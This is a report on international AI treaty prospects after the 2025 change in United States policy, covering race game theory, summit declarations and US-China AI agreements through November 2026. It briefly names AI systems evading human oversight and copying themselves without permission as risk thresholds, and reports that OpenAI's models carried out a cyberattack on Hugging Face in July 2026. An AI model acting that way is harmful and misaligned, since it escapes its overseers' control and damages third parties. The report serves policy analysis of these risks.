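# International AI treaties after the 2025 change in United States policy, and what it means for coordinating an AI takeoff

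## What would an AI treaty do, and what existed before 2025?

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) is a written agreement that binds states under international law to rules on developing or using AI. No treaty in force limits how capable a system anyone may build. Some researchers and campaigners want one that does, because they fear that countries and companies racing each other will build systems nobody can control. Since January 2025, the chances of such a treaty have depended heavily on the United States, where most of the leading developers work and the government has turned against global governance of AI.

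The proposals concern *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and what may come after it. *Superintelligence*, which nobody has built, is AI that surpasses the best humans in essentially every intellectual task. *Takeoff* is the period that would lead to superintelligence, beginning when AI systems automate AI research and ending when they surpass human experts in every field. This period could be short if each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. Experts disagree about how likely losing control of AI is and how soon it could happen.

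Most proposals would control AI through *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run it. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives two reasons for controlling compute. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, so a FLOP limit works as a first filter for dangerous ones. Chips are also physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them far easier to count than ideas. But the filter is rough, because the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that could break down. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, so any fixed limit goes out of date.

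### Why each side speeds up

In a *race*, each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it fears the other will get ahead. People usually explain this by comparison with the nuclear arms race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple numerical example. Building the weapon lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that is the only one to get it can take 2 from its rival. In each cell of the table, country A's result comes first.

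| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A speeds up** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and +1 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets −2 by holding back and −1 by speeding up too. Speeding up is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both get −1 when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not help, since each side gains by breaking it. A treaty would have to change these payoffs by making cheating easy to detect and punishing it.

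*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from managing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

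That second case matters a great deal, because superintelligence differs from a bomb in one respect: it might ruin the country that builds it. The LessWrong essay adds this possibility to the game. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. If someone does, there is some probability *p* that the system escapes control and both sides suffer a catastrophe; otherwise the builder wins and the other side loses. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Take winning as worth 1, losing as −1 and catastrophe as −9, and country A's expected results are these:

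| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A speeds up | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both speed up | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B speeds up | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 5 per cent, this is still a prisoner's dilemma, but at 20 per cent A no longer gains by defecting if its rival holds back. A's incentive to defect disappears when the expected loss from catastrophe equals the expected gain from winning. This happens at *p* = W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the catastrophe. The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

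Above the switch point, the game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race. The race is stable because a country that expects its rival to speed up does better by speeding up too (−1.8 against −2.6). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it fits a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Both governments would prefer restraint, but they lack confidence in each other. In this case, a treaty would mainly provide *verification*, the means by which each party checks that the others keep the agreement.

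How reassuring this is depends on what leaders believe. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that winning could be as good for the winner as catastrophe would be bad, which would raise the switch point to 50 per cent or more. Both the essay and the RAND study also assume that the two countries estimate the risk equally. If one government puts it at 2 per cent and the other at 20, the first still gains by cheating, and the second has good reason to expect that.

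Racing over time creates a further difficulty, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models by splitting the race into rounds. In every round, a player scores more by choosing the unsafe option, whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players score more than two safe ones (2 points each against 1). But the risk of losing everything accumulates over the race. Leaving that risk aside, two unsafe players can expect 68 points each in total and two safe players 59, so mutual safety gives the better expected result once the accumulated risk passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. Even then, the unsafe option still scores more in each round. A real developer deciding whether to start one more training run may be in much the same position.

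### Four kinds of agreement

People use "AI treaty" loosely, for at least four kinds of agreement, and most of them would leave the payoffs above as they are.

A *political declaration* is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. It can record a shared worry, but governments can easily sign it and then ignore it with few consequences.

A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. The classic examples are hotlines and promises to notify the other side of an accident or a test. Such a measure could help two governments that already want restraint but doubt each other, though it doesn't help if either government would rather win.

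Treaties on the *use* of AI bind their parties, but they govern what people do with AI systems, for instance in courts, policing or weapons. A state could comply fully with such a treaty and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty of this kind.

Treaties on the *development* of frontier AI would limit what states and companies may build, or how fast. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set a level of training compute above which a developer would need to meet safety requirements. Some add a higher level above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, or nobody could. Governments have adopted none of these proposals, and Scholefield and colleagues found that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. This report's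 main question is about development treaties because only they would directly affect the race. They would also be the most ambitious form of *takeoff coordination*, which means any arrangement by which rival developers or states jointly control the pace and safety of a takeoff.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2024

The main AI documents that the United States helped bring about in 2023 and 2024 were not legally binding. Only those from a summit in Seoul came close to addressing the pace of AI development.

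The series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or through failures of human control. This was a substantial acknowledgment for a first statement that included China, but the commitments were more limited. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which they accepted might differ. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and set no limit on what anyone could build.

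Fewer countries took part in the agreements at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but they went a little further. Ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The Australian Department of Industry reproduces both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the ministerial meetings but did not join the statement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without proper safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight and copy itself without permission. A development treaty would need definitions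 like these. But the ministers set no consequences for crossing a threshold, and stated only an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The only pledge in the record that could have stopped a system from being built came from companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary. Each company would set its own thresholds, with outside input, and could later change its approach if it publicly explained why. The pledge also did not protect a company that kept it while its rivals carried on, which would put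 that company in the worst cell of the first table.

The Biden administration sought broad agreement on AI at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution without a vote. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that more than 120 other member states backed it. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported that China was a co-sponsor and that the resolution was non-binding. The text, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), covers only non-military AI and deals mostly with sustainable development and poorer countries' access to the technology. Its firmest passage addresses only the use of AI, and appeals to states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

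Military AI was handled separately, through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department unveiled in February 2023. By 1 November of that year, 32 states had endorsed it. They agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, that armed forces should test systems rigorously, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks stress in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that it adds nothing to any state's legal obligations. China and Russia were not among the early endorsers, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*.

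The first version of that declaration included a provision on nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop reported at its launch, but the November 2023 text does not. Paul Dean, a State Department official, later publicly invited China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons (Fox News, *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*). China did so in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese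 government made the same point in its summary, according to Dawn.

The Lima statement is the best evidence from the period that the United States and China could agree on a specific danger from AI. It was also an easy case, because neither leader had an obvious interest in letting a machine make a nuclear decision, so neither gave up an advantage. They announced no way to verify compliance. A limit on frontier development would require both countries to give up something they want.

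The year between Bletchley and Lima was a short time for diplomacy but a long one for AI development. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), from an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need, had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time at about four months, using a stricter 80 per cent success rate. Even the slower rate means an eightfold increase in a year. Laboratories also report that AI is taking over some of their own research, which is how a takeoff would begin. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in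 February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), found that agents could do all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). If it meets that date, governments that want rules in place beforehand have less than a year and a half to agree them.

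## How did United States policy on international AI rules change?

The United States helped write most of the voluntary AI agreements of 2023 and 2024. In February 2025, three weeks into President Trump's second term, it refused to sign one. His administration still went on to endorse an AI declaration alongside China, Iran and Russia, and to lead agreements of its own. In November 2026, Trump told the leaders of the Pacific economies that he would not allow global regulation of AI.

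### From Biden's order to the Paris summit

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. The order, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. The rule was domestic, but a development treaty would need something like it, because a government can't credibly promise that nobody on its territory is training a model above some limit unless it knows who is training what.

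Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The order had no provisions on treaties or international bodies. Trump put little in place of what he had revoked. He issued a fuller order only in June 2026, more than 16 months later, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

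Vice President J.D. Vance gave other governments their first clear account of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at the Paris AI summit, which followed earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he was there to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. He still asked for international regulatory regimes, but wanted them to foster AI rather than strangle it.

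The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which about 60 countries endorsed, including China and India. The signatories called for inclusive and sustainable AI and for better coordination of its governance. The statement was not binding, so fear of legal duties cannot explain the American refusal. Britain also declined, but for almost the opposite reason. Its government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

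### From selective engagement to total rejection

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 and devoted one of the plan's three parts to diplomacy and security. Officials wrote that they supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but objected to parts of existing efforts. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes their objections to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and the influence of Chinese companies on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They proposed using American seats in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for different rules, which requires the United States to keep those seats. The same part of the plan also directed officials to test frontier models for national-security risks, so the administration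 did take some dangers seriously.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Five months later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He was glad that the summits were no longer about "safety", but doubted that much had changed beyond the name. He said too many international forums, such as the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had a "general atmosphere of fear".

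Instead, he offered partner countries American chips and models that they could buy and run on their own territory, with help from American development finance and a new technology branch of the Peace Corps. He called this "real AI sovereignty".

Despite this speech, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. An Indian embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists the USA as number 86 of 89 endorsers, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the United States signed. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the total number of endorsers as 91.

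The United States probably signed the New Delhi summit's text more because the text had moved a long way towards the American position than because Washington had changed its mind. That position had hardened in the year since the Paris summit. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, but in New Delhi they took note of a set of platforms, playbooks and guiding principles for spreading AI more widely, and promised to respect national sovereignty while doing so.

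The administration was also leaving international organisations during this period. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 of them, many concerned with climate, development or human rights. The list did not include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development or the International Telecommunication Union, where governments do much of their work on AI principles and technical standards. Of the organisations the administration chose to leave, UNESCO came closest to being an AI body, since its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The administration decided in July 2025 to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, but the State Department's stated reasons were the organisation's social agenda and its admission of Palestine, not its work on AI.

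Trump stated the policy most bluntly at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", which Trump uses to mean AI in general rather than superintelligence in the stricter sense. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him at greater length. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully, though he did not explain who should manage them.

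### The case against global rules

The administration has made its case, with varying care, in speeches, interviews and posts. Its arguments are better than the slogans suggest, and supporters of a treaty would have to answer them.

Sovereignty comes first in most of the speeches. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", because it has to serve particular people with particular needs. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but they cannot remove an international body. He also argued that centralised control in the name of safety makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. This concern is especially serious for development treaties, because some proposals would give one international laboratory the sole right to train the most powerful models, and whoever controlled that laboratory would have enormous power.

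Local rules work well for local harms, such as an unfair hiring tool, but they don't help a country when somebody abroad builds a dangerous system and loses control of it. People in India cannot vote out the American or Chinese officials who let that happen, and a treaty may be their only way to influence whether it does. States choose to join treaties and can usually leave them, so signing one is a use of sovereignty.

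The administration has not applied the principle evenly either. American officials have warned the European Union against further regulation of AI, as Nextgov reported. At an event in Brussels in April 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said that the EU's rules were driving American companies away and leaving Europe with a technological lag that would take years to reverse. If governance must be local, Europeans would seem entitled to make this mistake. (The administration could reply that the EU is itself one of the supranational bodies it distrusts.)

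Kratsios objects to bureaucracy because he thinks centralised control slows the adoption of useful technology. He compared AI with nuclear power, which in his view could have been the basis for a future of abundance if fear had not led people to abandon it. A stronger version of this objection is that any technical limit in a treaty could be out of date before the treaty came into force. Treaties commonly take years to negotiate and ratify, while the length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months.

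States have negotiated and updated some treaties faster. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, although they had spent years failing to agree on a wider ban. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. An AI treaty could have a similar procedure for lowering its compute threshold as algorithms improve. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks, because high building costs, accidents and national politics hurt the industry much more than any treaty did, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly protects the right to civil nuclear energy. Still, the worry about speed seems justified for a broad convention that nearly 200 states would have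 to negotiate.

The argument about American leadership probably matters most to Trump. Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that a billion people were using the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. The leading country has the most to lose from a limit on frontier development. Trump expressed the fear behind this argument in a November 2026 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He added that China "has no guardrails", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

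The Chinese government has had binding rules on generative AI services since 2023, so the remark about China is wrong about Chinese law. More importantly, Trump's reasoning applies only if the United States stops while China carries on. China might well get ahead in that case, but no serious treaty proposal asks the United States to stop alone. The proposals would limit both countries at once and let each check on the other. This would freeze the American lead or slow its growth, without giving the lead to China. Whether that is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

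A supporter of the administration could still object that China would cheat on a mutual limit while the United States kept it. Better verification would answer that objection, so it does not show that American leadership and a treaty are incompatible.

The administration also fears that rivals would write the rules, and it has some evidence for this. Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition in UN bodies. In November 2025 President Xi used the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials wanted to base in Shanghai. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". An American official might reasonably suspect that the organisation would favour China's interests.

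But such meetings still happen when the United States stays away. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) describes how Trump left South Korea before the leaders met in Gyeongju, leaving Xi with little competition for attention. The AI Action Plan addresses this problem by recommending that the United States argue for its views inside the standard-setting bodies. A treaty between the United States and China alone would also avoid the problem, because neither country could impose a rule on the other.

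The remaining argument is that the gravest risks are not real. Kratsios said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy. Trump went further in September 2026, in a phone call to the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, that the audience at a technology conference could hear. According to Financial Express, he said that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The more careful version of this doubt is quite strong. Nobody has built a superintelligence, experts disagree widely about the danger, and it is much easier to foresee the harm to people who would go without new medicines or higher incomes during a pause.

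Being unsure about a risk is different from knowing that it is small, however. In the LessWrong essay's example, even a fairly small chance of catastrophe made racing ahead of a restrained rival a bad choice. Kratsios and Trump have not said how likely they think losing control of AI is, or what probability would change their minds. Some of the people asking for more caution build the systems themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him in asking for more government oversight. Kratsios's point about established companies is a reason to be suspicious of them, because strict rules might shut out their competitors. But self-interest does not easily explain why a company would ask for its own main product to improve more slowly. The concern also no longer rests on theory alone. The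 Korea Times reports that OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The attack was far from a world takeover, but it makes "hoax" a poor description of the risk.

Distrust of bureaucracies and of Chinese influence in large organisations is a reason to oppose a global regulator with many members, but a much weaker reason to oppose a treaty between two governments that each have a veto. The leadership argument and the doubts about risk apply more broadly, because anyone who fully accepts them has a reason to refuse any limit on frontier AI.

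### The agreements the administration did want

A popular reading of the record is that the administration rejects international institutions but not agreements as such. Some good evidence supports this reading. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. Trump proposed an AI verification system "that everyone can trust" and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

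Trump gave no details of how his proposal would work. It is still striking, because advocates of an AI treaty also want trusted verification of a binding treaty. But his scheme would use AI to check compliance with a limit on a weapon that the United States had already given up. Nobody would check AI itself, and the scheme would place no burden on American developers.

In June 2026, Helberg showed a more limited openness to international coordination at an event held by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries against "real-world harms". His examples were cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided what to do about this. People can already observe all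 of these harms, so his examples would not include the loss of control that treaty advocates fear most. Cyberattacks by AI systems may come to connect the two concerns, since the Hugging Face attack was both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

Helberg has been more active on supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported in June on Pax Silica, an American initiative on the chips, minerals and other goods behind AI. On 15 November, four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States signed a declaration under the initiative in San Francisco with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Amid competition from China, they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and to treat supply chain security as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other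 Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). So the administration was willing to coordinate AI policy with other countries to help its own side stay ahead, including on the physical goods that a compute treaty would need to track.

| Date | Agreement or proposal | What it involved | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Voluntary cooperation on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined |
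| September 2025 | AI verification of the Biological Weapons Convention | Checking a ban already in force | Trump proposed it |
| November 2025 | APEC pact on AI | Cooperation through a consultative forum | Approved, with the other members |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trust | Endorsed |
| November 2026 | San Francisco declaration | Protecting technology and supply chains | Signed, with nine partners |

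The reading about institutions explains most of this table, but not the administration's refusal of the Paris statement. That statement was as voluntary as the New Delhi declaration, which the administration accepted, and it created no regulator. The content seems to have mattered more than the form, since the Paris signatories wanted closer coordination of AI governance, while those in New Delhi mostly wanted more AI. Timing may also have mattered, because the administration was only three weeks into office at the time of the Paris statement and had good reason to show that it was different from the last one.

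A simpler rule fits all five cases. The administration accepts agreements that spread American technology or strengthen the American position, and refuses those that might lead to limits on American developers. The wording of Trump's speech in Shenzhen supports this. He objected to "anything to control or stifle SI" as well as "globalist regulation", so his objection covered every kind of limit, including one agreed between two countries, and not only institutions.

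Trump has been less consistent about limits at home. In September 2026, responding to Amodei and the others, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about. Eight weeks later, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and said that the risks were manageable (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He said he was ready to work with the Democrats on safeguards, provided that regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He presumably meant domestic law rather than a treaty, since he was talking about working with Democrats.

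The Trump administration had been controlling AI companies for some time. Trump claimed in September to have stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government also asks companies to voluntarily submit new models before release so that officials can check them for cybersecurity and national-security risks. Trump seems comfortable with control over AI when he holds it, but that is far from accepting a treaty that would require him to give some of it up. Still, examining frontier models before release is giving the government some of the knowledge it would need to join a treaty.

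The condition he gave to CBS also leaves more room for a treaty than the speech in Shenzhen. A limit that applied equally to both countries, and that each could verify, would not put the United States in second place. Such a treaty would not need a global institution, since the United States and Russia handled compliance with the New START nuclear weapons treaty through a commission of only the two countries. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi on the day of the Shenzhen speech. The ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the two leaders had agreed on.

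## What have the United States and China agreed?

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This is more than the two countries had agreed on before. Before the September talks, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

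Judging by what the two governments have made public, nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 binds them under international law or limits what AI they develop. An agreement would have to do both to restrain the AI race directly.

| Date | Item | Who announced it | Does it bind? | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Plan to hold government talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry | No | No |
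| September | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | No | No |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | No | No |
| 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | US Treasury Secretary, as an expectation | No | No |
| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | US Treasury Secretary, on television | No | No, only military use |
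| 19 November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters | No | Neither side has said |

### From Beijing to Washington

On AI, the Beijing summit produced only an agreement to hold talks. Asked at a press briefing on 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the presidents had discussed AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries should promote AI development and improve AI governance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

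Even a decision to talk was a change, because the two countries had held no official talks on AI since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society noted that the Geneva channel did not continue under the new American administration. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

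The new talks began in New York on 20 September, four days before the Washington summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no further details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

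At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts' passages on AI.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
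|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

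The substance is the same in both accounts. The two sides would "exchange views", which falls well short of negotiating, and they gave benefits as much prominence as risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. This difference does no harm in a promise to talk. In a treaty that limited "frontier models" or "superintelligence", a similar disagreement about words could determine which systems each country was allowed to build.

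The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is separate from the AI channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced few breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Who leads the talks, and have they met?

The two countries have held at least one session of the dialogue, if the New York session counts. The Chinese Commerce Ministry described that session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both September texts included a promise of another exchange by the end of November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen with Bessent present, and the governments may count that as the promised exchange.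 Neither government appears to have announced a separate session.

Bessent and He still lead for their countries. In Geneva, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Chinese one from the foreign ministry. Bessent and He have the advantage of being more senior than the officials who led those talks, and they see their presidents often. But they must also settle tariffs, chips and minerals, so they have many reasons to trade a concession on AI for something else, or to drop AI when the rest of the negotiations go badly.

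Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He repeated that they would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow development, and he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

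The exchange on testing may be the most useful item for a future treaty. Governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability until they have a shared way to measure it, and the ministers at the Seoul summit had only begun to describe possible thresholds. Testing methods are also easier to share than results. An American official could explain how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons without revealing how well any American model did. But Bessent described an expectation rather than an agreement, and learning about a rival's tests would not limit what a government could build.

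### What happened in Shenzhen?

The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is an understanding about military AI, which Bessent announced on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the presidents met. He said they had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

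These versions would have quite different effects. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a human would be too slow. A rule covering *any* military decision would seem to forbid using the guns this way, while a rule about launching *major* operations would not affect them. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could mean that an officer weighs the evidence and decides, or that he has three seconds to approve what a machine recommends. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

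The understanding is also poorly documented. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA. The closest Chinese wording is Xinhua's more general report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

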